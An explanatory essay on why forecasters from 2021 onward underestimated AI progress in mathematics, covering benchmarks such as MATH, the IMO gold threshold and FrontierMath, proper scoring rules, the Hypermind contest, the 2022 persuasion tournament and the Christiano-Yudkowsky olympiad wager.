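# Why forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics, and what follows for forecasting AI capabilities

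## What was forecast and how a miss is measured

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics estimate, usually as probabilities, what AI systems will be able to solve or prove by a given date. Since 2021, paid forecasters, volunteers on public websites, AI researchers and bettors have made many such forecasts, and most of those that have come due underestimated progress. In one early case, forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of school competition problems to reach 12.7% by the middle of 2022, and it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who had commissioned that forecast, soon gave a talk about what people should and should not conclude from the miss, according to its abstract (Steinhardt, 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*).

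Since then, people have disagreed about whether forecasters misjudged AI mathematics in one direction, which a few memorable misses cannot settle. They have also disagreed about whether we can infer anything about other AI forecasts from such a bias.

### The yardsticks

Most of the forecasts concern the best score on a benchmark, meaning the highest credible result by any AI system at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

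The earliest benchmark in this record is MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Each problem has a short answer that a program can check. The best model they tried got 6.9%. Six university students who worked through 20 of the problems by hand in an hour scored between 40% and 90%. Scoring by final answer is quick and leaves little room for dispute, but it ignores the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets full credit.

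The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that under the regulations about half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in the approximate ratio 1:2:3. The gold threshold is therefore set each year so that roughly one contestant in twelve reaches it. It was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). An AI system that scored 30 points every year would have reached gold standard in 2021, 2024 and 2026 but missed it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Whether a forecast of AI gold in a particular year comes true therefore depends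 partly on that year's paper.

Formal proof benchmarks replace the human marker with a computer. In a language such as Lean, the user states a theorem in code and writes a proof, and the software checks that each step is valid and that the proof is complete. *miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 school, undergraduate and olympiad problems in this form. The paper's model proved 24.6% of the Lean test statements in one attempt and 29.2% within eight. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 640 problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. GPT-4 proved one of the 640 in Lean, with ten attempts at each. By August 2026, the system in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had proved all 672 problems in an enlarged version of the set. PutnamBench is therefore saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that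 its scores no longer distinguish them.

A formal score depends on both the number of attempts and the wording of the formal statements. About 60% of Putnam problems require the contestant to find an answer (such as a number or a set of functions) and then prove it correct. In miniF2F, the formal statement of such a problem already contains the answer, which can remove most of the difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues keep the answer separate, so testers can choose whether to supply it.

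FrontierMath consists of several hundred original and mostly unpublished maths problems. A typical one would take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts them by difficulty: Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. For each problem, the AI system submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point or none. At launch in late 2024 the best result was about 2%, as one of the later problem-writers recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that makes the benchmark, corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, which left 338 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Where the stored answer was wrong, a system that solved the problem correctly lost the point, so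 scores on the old version should be read with some care.

Famous open problems have no answer key. Forecasters predict whether somebody will find a proof or a counterexample by a given date and whether mathematicians, or a proof checker, will accept it. Some benchmarks now consist entirely of such problems. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists among its September 2026 announcements, contains 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026 and all stated in Lean. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

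Whichever of these measures is used, a forecast needs a resolution rule, the written condition that decides what counts. The record on MATH was 69.6% on 30 June 2023. Shortly afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued in the comments over whether that counted. One of them, apparently from the team that had built MATH, replied that the questions assumed no calculator, since a short script can try a thousand possibilities and turn many competition problems into programming exercises. The text on the forecasting site did not mention this assumption. Traders had a similar dispute over Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, where some dismissed a 32% score that OpenAI had reported for its own model.

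### The forecasters

Paid crowds are groups of forecasters who earn money for accuracy. Steinhardt's contest used one on the platform Hypermind. Open platforms let anyone take part. The largest in this record is Metaculus, whose headline figure, the "community prediction", is a time-adjusted median of all forecasts on a question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says this figure is more accurate than most individual forecasters because their errors partly cancel and the aggregate updates more often.

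Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They may have no special knowledge of AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

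Surveyed researchers know the field, but a survey usually asks each for one answer and doesn't reward accuracy, which may affect their forecasts considerably. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the paid generalist forecasters had. Steinhardt reversed that impression a year later, when experts who gave numerical forecasts, with small payments for accuracy, did better than the generalists. Steinhardt suspected that the change was partly due to effort and partly to self-selection.

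On betting markets, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. On Manifold, which uses play money, the market *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* at one point gave a 99.2% probability to the range from 28 to 34 points, and the actual cutoff fell within it. A market price differs from a survey average in that a trader who disagrees can move it, though it may not move far if there are few traders or the stakes are small.

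### Medians, intervals and percentiles

Someone who forecasts a benchmark score properly gives a whole distribution, with more probability on some scores than on others. The median of that distribution is the score with half of the probability on each side. The same word also serves for the middle value of a group's forecasts, and the two can differ. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* has an example of group medians, on the question of when AI will forecast better than superforecasters do: 2028 for the median superforecaster, 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the median member of the public. (Superforecasters were here the group that expected the fastest progress, which is not their usual place in the mathematics record.)

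A credible interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 90% interval typically runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forecaster's distribution. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one outcome in ten should fall outside such intervals.

An outcome's percentile is the share of probability that the forecaster placed below it. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the best scores in June 2023 on MATH and on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so progress was a little slower than Steinhardt's median in mathematics and a little faster on the exams. Neither result was surprising. A result at the 99th percentile would have been one that the forecaster gave about a 1% chance of being reached or passed. When the forecast is of a date,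 faster progress than expected gives a low percentile, because the AI system arrives earlier.

### Scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question the two common measures of error are the Brier score and the log score. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

and the log score is

−ln p

if the event happened, or −ln(1 − p) if it did not. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets out both in this form, as losses, so that a lower number is better and 0 is perfect.

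Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will solve a certain problem this year. One says the chance is 2%, and the other says 20%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 1.61 | 0.0400 | 0.22 |

Suppose two people think an AI system is unlikely to solve a problem, but one gives it ten times the probability that the other does. If the system solves the problem, their log scores differ by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Their Brier scores are closer together because a Brier score can never exceed 1, while the log score grows without limit as the probability given to the event approaches zero.

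The 2% forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a true chance of 2% happen one time in fifty. Individual scores mean little, as Metaculus also warns its users, but the table allows a comparison over a long run of similar questions. Someone who always gives 2% gains 0.20 on the log score each time the event doesn't happen and loses 2.30 each time it does, so they come out ahead only if fewer than about 8% of the events occur. On the Brier score, the threshold is 11%.

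Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property, such as one that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome, with higher scores better. Under that rule, someone predicting whether a die will land on six would score better on average by reporting 5% than by reporting the true figure of about 17%.

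Publications use different scoring conventions, which can make a poor forecast look twice as bad, or even good. Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so its log scores are negative and higher is better. The Brier score for several possible outcomes adds up the squared errors over all of them, so for a yes-or-no question it is double the figure above (scoringrules, *The theory of proper scoring rules*). For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the log score replaces p with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual outcome.

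### When an error is systematic

Neither score shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecaster who expected 40% and one who expected 80% may do equally badly when the result is 60%. Measuring bias requires signed errors, such as the AI's actual score minus the median forecast, or the median forecast date minus the actual date, so that a positive number means AI moved faster than expected. Systematic underestimation means that these errors tend to be positive across many separate questions, beyond what bad luck or one shared surprise would produce.

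The direction of a miss matters because the same people can err in opposite directions on different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress and overestimated climate technology. A general habit of expecting too little from new technology would not produce that pattern. In the case of direct air capture, the median forecasts for 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts, but only 0.01 million tonnes were captured.

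If a forecaster is unbiased, outcomes should fall on either side of the median forecast about equally often. Ten independent outcomes would all land on the fast side by chance only once in 1,024 tries. But if a single new training method raises scores on ten benchmarks in the same year, the ten misses share a cause and are hardly stronger evidence of bias than one miss.

Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* proposes a rough correction. A hundred identical questions should count as one. For a group of N questions that are logically related, such as whether the same quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets the weight

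log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

so that three such questions count as 1.5 and sixty-four as about six. Applied to the ten benchmarks, the formula gives a total weight of 3.1, and three independent misses on the fast side would happen by luck one time in eight. Steinhardt's contest asked about each benchmark at four successive dates, which on the same reckoning amounts to a little under two questions. The formula is only a convention, and Metaculus accepts that reasonable people will disagree about how closely two questions are related. Still, the choice has consequences. In its 2024 tournament for forecasting programs, one program that had answered more than 100 questions dropped from 18th place to 36th when the organisers applied the weights.

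The questions also have to come from a list fixed in advance. Anyone who collects striking misses afterward will find a bias, even if the full set of forecasts is unbiased or biased the other way.

### A wrong median and a narrow interval

An outcome can fall far out in the tail of a forecast because the median was in the wrong place or because the forecaster was too sure of it. Forecasts of the best MATH score for 2024 help separate these explanations, because their medians were close but their 95th percentiles differed. Steinhardt's forecast, from the summer of 2022, had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A year later, with more evidence, the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed Steinhardt's 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts', compared with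 the 5% implied by each original forecast. Steinhardt attributes the difference to practice, and adds that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

With enough questions, medians that are too low can be distinguished from intervals that are too narrow. If the medians are too low but the intervals are about the right width, outcomes cluster in the high percentiles of the forecasts and few land near the bottom. Too many outcomes land at both ends when the medians are sound but the intervals are too narrow. Forecasters can have both faults at once, and then a moderate error in the median puts the result outside the interval. Some of the narrowness may have come from the software, since a participant in Steinhardt's contest recalled that Hypermind capped the width of the distributions people could enter.

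## The case for systematic underestimation, beginning with MATH in 2021

Some people who have studied these forecasts think a lasting bias made forecasters underestimate AI progress in mathematics, and that forecasters should correct for it. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued for a broad version of this view in 2023 on their blog, Planned Obsolescence. They wrote that most people in 2021 were "systematically and severely underestimating progress in language models". They expected many experts to be surprised again soon, and warned that underestimating near-term progress could be very risky.

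Applied to mathematics, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Different groups, working in different years and with different methods, have mostly erred on the same side. AI systems scored higher, or reached a milestone sooner, than the forecasters expected.
- Many outcomes fell far into the tails of the forecasts, so the forecasters were also too confident that progress would not be very fast.
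- People who forecast AI mathematics should therefore move their medians earlier and give more probability to very fast progress.

The oldest evidence for both premises is the contest that Steinhardt's research group ran in 2021.

### The Hypermind contest

The contest opened on Hypermind in August 2021 and took entries until the end of September. Participants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool split across the four dates, with larger payouts for the later ones. Two more questions, about computing power, brought the total prize money to $30,000.

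Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures robustness, or how well a system classifies small pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and there were good reasons to expect slow progress. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that accuracy barely rose with model size. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 5.2%, less than a specially trained GPT-2 about a hundredth of its size. They estimated from the trend that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. When they released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond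 what models could do.

Against that background, the crowd's forecast was fairly bold. Its median prediction was a score on MATH of 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The last figure surprised Steinhardt, who wrote that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%. The crowd's trend also made a score of 80% by about 2028 plausible. Steinhardt said this "still just seems wild to me", but he assumed that the forecasters were right.

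The first results came due on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical text, held the MATH record. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model that day. According to Planned Obsolescence, the crowd had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

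The directions of these errors prove little by themselves. Even if the crowd were unbiased, at least three of four independent outcomes would show faster progress than forecast about 31% of the time. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence, because the MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. If the crowd were well calibrated, two or more of four independent outcomes would do so only about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both test language models, though, so their scores are not really independent and the true probability is higher.

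Participants in the same contest, using the same software and competing for the same prizes, overestimated progress on robustness, which complicates the case for systematic underestimation. Steinhardt took the mixed results as a worrying sign that AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged. The overestimate also suggests that participants did not simply guess low on everything, but it was only 3.8 points and stayed inside the 90% interval, so it is weak evidence for any pattern.

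### Prizes, software and skill

Perhaps the contest was just a poor one. The prizes were small, with each $5,000 pool shared among 60 to 70 participants, an average of about $80 per person, or $20 for each date. Eli Lifland, a generalist forecaster with a strong record who took part, also complained that the fixed pool discouraged people from explaining their reasoning, because helping a rival reduced their own expected winnings.

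Lifland complained more sharply about Hypermind's cap on the width of distributions, which varied between questions for no clear reason. When publishing the forecasts, Lifland said they should all have been substantially wider and advised readers to focus mostly on the medians. Another participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that the site also plotted the current scores, and suspected that this had anchored less informed forecasters to low numbers.

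The limit on width may well have mattered for MMLU. Lifland gave a 40% chance that, without it, the outcome would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. The limit does not explain the error on MATH. Lifland had not used all the available width on that question, and was 90% sure that 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile even with a free choice of shape. A cap on width also mainly affects the tails, and the crowd's median was wrong by a factor of four.

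The participants' skill is harder to assess. Cotra and Piper call them superforecasters, but as far as Lifland could tell, anyone could enter. Steinhardt later said that these particular forecasters either had not seemed very good at AI questions or had not tried hard enough.

A separate forecast lets us check these explanations together. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The hourly rate was high, and the group used a tool called Elicit, which put no limits on the shape of their distributions. They gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 record would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in the middle of 2022. The Hypermind crowd, with worse pay and worse software, had put its median for June 2025 at 52%.

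So better conditions did not produce a better forecast. Lifland, too, expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about speed, and particularly doubted the crowd's MATH forecast for 2025. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so the two forecasts may not be independent. Lifland still finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round of the tournament, slightly above the middle, which suggests that many participants made the same mistake.

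Steinhardt, who knew the field and had helped to build MATH, had also expected less progress than the crowd did. He suspected that most AI researchers had too, though none had registered a forecast. The low stakes and the software probably made the contest's forecasts worse, but they cannot explain why people who did not face those problems, or who knew more about AI, expected even less progress.

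In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland explains having underestimated how quickly researchers would find the many easy improvements that remained after GPT-3 drew attention to language models. Lifland had also given too little weight to how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, models overtook humans in about a year and a half. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of LAMBADA, where scores rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. Evans acknowledged the benefit of hindsight but thought that even a MATH score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance. If they are right, forecasters already had evidence in 2021 for giving much more probability to very high scores.

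### The best score one day earlier

Lewkowycz and colleagues published Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the contest would have shown a different kind of error.

The best published result until then was 6.9%, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues. The 1 June 2022 version of *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives 8.8% as the previous best. By either figure, the forecast of 12.7% was too high on 29 June. If 6.9% is correct, the record had not moved since the contest began, which was the lowest possible outcome because a record cannot fall.

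Models that were already public could do better than the record, though. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, on MATH, and it scored 19.1%. Drori and colleagues were using the same model by 1 June. So for at least a month before the question resolved, anyone with access to the model could probably have scored above the crowd's forecast, but nobody had published its score on the full benchmark.

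Drori and colleagues did publish higher scores, on a sample of 90 problems, 15 from each of six subjects. They left out geometry and excluded questions that contained images or required proofs. Davinci-002 scored 42.2% when given worked examples and told to think step by step. Chance alone hardly explains the gap between 42.2% and 19.1%, since the standard error on 90 problems is only about five points. The choice of problems and the prompting must account for much of it, and Lewkowycz and colleagues mention both as reasons the results are hard to compare.

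Drori and colleagues' best result was higher still, with 81.1% of the sample answered correctly. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, wrote a program for each problem, and a computer ran it. This would break the no-calculator rule that the benchmark's makers had in mind. The procedure was also generous. When a program gave a wrong answer, the researchers added a similar solved problem to the prompt and tried again, with up to five such examples, so they needed the correct answers to know when to stop. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) called the system impressive but Drori and colleagues' description of it "very much overstated".

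| What counts as the best score on 29 June 2022 | Score | Error of the 12.7% forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues | 6.9% | −5.8 |
| Previous best, according to Drori and colleagues | 8.8% | −3.9 |
| davinci-002, as tested for the Minerva paper | 19.1% | +6.4 |
| davinci-002 on 90 selected problems | 42.2% | +29.5 |
| Codex running programs on the same 90 problems | 81.1% | +68.4 |

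Contestants had to forecast a score on the benchmark, so one of the top two rows is the natural reading. On that reading, the forecast would have been a few points too optimistic.

Minerva reached 50.3% about 35 months earlier than the crowd's forecast implied. A straight line between the crowd's medians for June 2024 and June 2025 reaches that score at about the end of May 2025. This is a large error, and bad luck with the date doesn't explain it. When a score jumps, the error of a forecast for a fixed date depends heavily on whether the date falls just before or just after the jump, but a one-day delay to Minerva would have changed the 35-month gap by only one day.

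The crowd also underestimated progress for the contest's later dates. In 2021 it forecast a score of 21% for June 2023, but the record by then was 69.6%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 1 January 2025. The answer was 94.8%, so the crowd's forecast of 52% for June 2025 was at least 43 points too low. McAleese (2024), in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI's o1 had already reached about 95% in September 2024. That was well above the level Steinhardt had found hard to believe for 2028.

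If Minerva had appeared on 1 July, the contest's first forecast for MATH would have been slightly high and the later ones still far too low. The later errors are not independent evidence, since each new record starts from the last, but they show that the conclusion that the crowd underestimated progress does not depend on Google's publication date.

Before Minerva, Matthew Barnett and a partner called Tamay had offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would happen by January 2026. One milestone was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. After Minerva, one of the two concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The 19.1% for davinci-002 is relevant to this explanation of the miss, because the old record had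 come from a version of GPT-2 and existing models could already do better.

This argument has some merit, since an existing model scored nearly three times the published record as soon as somebody tested it properly. But 19.1% is still far below 50.3%, and even if the bettor was right, forecasters can make the same mistake with any new benchmark that few people have tried. The first scores will then be a poor guide to what current models can do, and forecasts based on them will tend to be too low.

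### From one contest to a pattern

The first premise requires misses by different people in different years, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that in the tournament's initial stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 95th percentile of only 55% for the best MATH score in 2024. Minerva was within five points of that at about the time they made their forecasts. Some of the superforecasters may have run out of time, and the AI experts, whose forecasts were much higher, may simply have heard of Minerva sooner.

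This was largely the same miss as Hypermind's. The contest's crowd, Lifland, Samotsvety and the superforecasters in their initial stage all failed to foresee the same jump on one benchmark, so their errors together count as little more than one surprise.

The tournament's final forecasts are better evidence, because participants made them around October 2022, when Minerva was already public. At least one forecaster cited the contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Even so, the superforecasters gave the MATH outcome a 9.3% probability and the experts gave it 21.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

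These numbers support the claim about direction more than the claim about tails. An event with a 21% chance happens about one time in five, so none of the three results badly surprised the experts. The superforecasters were more surprised, but far less than the Hypermind crowd had been. Forecasters who already knew about one large miss still underestimated progress, but by less.

Cotra and Piper also draw on AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In mid-2022, respondents expected AI to need years to do tasks such as writing an essay for a high school history class. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this within months. Respondents to the 2016 survey, however, underestimated progress in language and programming but overestimated it in games and robotics. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that forecasters underestimate language models than that they underestimate AI in general. This still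 applies to most of the mathematics discussed so far, since language models set the records on MATH.

Forecasters who believe they underestimate AI progress still seem to do so. In mid-January 2026, Cotra published AI forecasts for that year. By early March, the forecast on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra had also predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later in the year decided that this forecast had failed too, though that case proved more ambiguous on closer inspection.

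It is less clear how far forecasters should move their other forecasts. A reader of Lifland's retrospective argued in 2022 that, since all the misses had underestimated progress, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Lifland thought a few data points could not support so strong a conclusion. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community expected more progress than occurred. Lifland considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

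Lifland moved the median forecast for transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) from roughly 2060 to about 2050, partly because of MATH. Lifland called the adjustment intuitive and the method "very brittle", because it started from how surprising the result felt and lacked a clear model of which abilities AI systems were still missing.

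## Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal

Forecasts of a MATH score could be wrong by a few points or by forty, but most forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad concerned a single event, whether an AI system would reach the gold standard. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Both systems scored exactly the minimum for gold, however, so the seemingly large forecasting error depended partly on luck.

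### The wager between Christiano and Yudkowsky

While debating how AI would develop in November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they clearly disagreed, and found one about the olympiad. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold, within the contestants' time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which is a slightly looser condition. He chose that wording because the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems, required developers to open-source their system before the contest, and a capable system could fail that requirement for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

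Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem on any of the four papers. A rule set in advance counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those two cases, problem 3 counted as the hardest. Christiano guessed, without much thought, that the chance of a bronze or silver medal was about 20%.

The gap between 8% and 4% reflects Christiano's belief that machines would fail at problems requiring an original idea. Among people, solving those problems is closely correlated with winning gold, but a machine might collect its points from types of problem that suit it, such as geometry and three-variable inequalities, and it would have four contests in which to get a favourable paper. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar competition gave the 2015 olympiad as an example, and thought a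 specialised program might have scored 35 points on that paper without coming close to solving the combinatorics in problem 6.

Neither side bet money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should earn one "bit" of credibility if an AI won gold. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because he had given the event twice the probability. Christiano would gain much less if no AI won gold, because his 92% probability of that outcome was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Their log scores would differ by 0.69 if an AI won gold and by 0.09 if none did. Christiano later decided that readers need not adjust their trust by this much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

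Christiano's first estimates were even lower, starting with a snap judgement that gold by 2025 was out of the question. Christiano raised the figure within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano, who had been at the 2008 olympiad, later called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Christiano also thought that wanting to stay consistent had kept the final figure down.

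Others expected gold sooner. One reader of the wager guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another gave 30% on intuition. On the Manifold market that opened for the wager, a trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would lock up the stake for years. Such a long wait gives traders little reason to correct a price, so 40% may have been higher than most informed traders believed. It was still much closer to the outcome than either party's figure.

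### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced more careful forecasts. Of its 169 participants, roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in separate online groups of superforecasters and experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later, the superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments. The tournament had four stages, and the last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive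 explanations and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so low effort is a weaker explanation here than in Steinhardt's contest. But they had 59 main questions to cover, so a typical participant may have spent less than an hour on the olympiad.

The organisers acknowledged in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the discussion changed few minds. Participants who commented on the announcement said this was partly because feedback often took more than a week to arrive, other people's notes were hasty and hard to follow, and the teams consisted mostly of anonymous usernames. Readers also questioned the sample because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the more dramatic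 possibilities.

The olympiad result surprised both groups more than the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
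| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The three benchmark results are closely related, since better language models raised all of them. But the olympiad figure limits how far this excuses the forecasts, because four events, however closely related, cannot all happen more often than the least likely one. If each group's figures in the table were one person's probabilities, the superforecasters would have given this combination of outcomes at most a 2.3% chance, and the experts at most 8.6%. The experts' figure for gold was almost the same as Christiano's, and the superforecasters' was less than a third of the experts'.

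It's tempting to conclude that the experts simply understood AI better. The climate questions count against this. Here too the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and this time it made them less accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram. The experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecast for direct air capture was also further off. Someone who was merely more optimistic about technology in general would have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on climate, which is what the experts did. (The people answering each set of questions as domain experts were not the same, so this explanation is only a possibility.)

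Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms. The low figures for AI therefore came from people who were generally competent forecasters.

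### The silver-level result of 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had solved four of that year's six olympiad problems. AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, and the gold threshold that year was 29.

One more point would not have won Yudkowsky the wager, because some of the solutions had taken up to three days, while contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

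AlphaProof also solved problem 6, which almost no contestant managed, but this doesn't refute Christiano's 4% forecast, because of the rule about which problem was hardest. In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. The rule served its purpose by excluding a problem that could be solved through long case-by-case analysis. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined the proof of problem 6 and found that AlphaProof had applied the given condition over and over, in more cases than any person would want to write out. The two problems that AlphaProof missed were both combinatorics and could not be solved this way.

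Traders on the wager's Manifold market had reacted before the announcement. The price rose 20 points after an online article, later retracted, said DeepMind had reached silver, and another 30 when DeepMind confirmed it. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, which describes a bet against Michael Vassar, gained an update saying that victory now looked very likely.

That bet used the rules of a Metaculus question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), but dropped the requirement that the winning system be open source. Metaculus users had been forecasting the date of an AI gold since March 2021, and by October 2024 the question's title stated the open-source requirement. At that time 281 people had forecast, and the median date was July 2026. A quarter of the probability fell before March 2025 and another quarter after October 2028.

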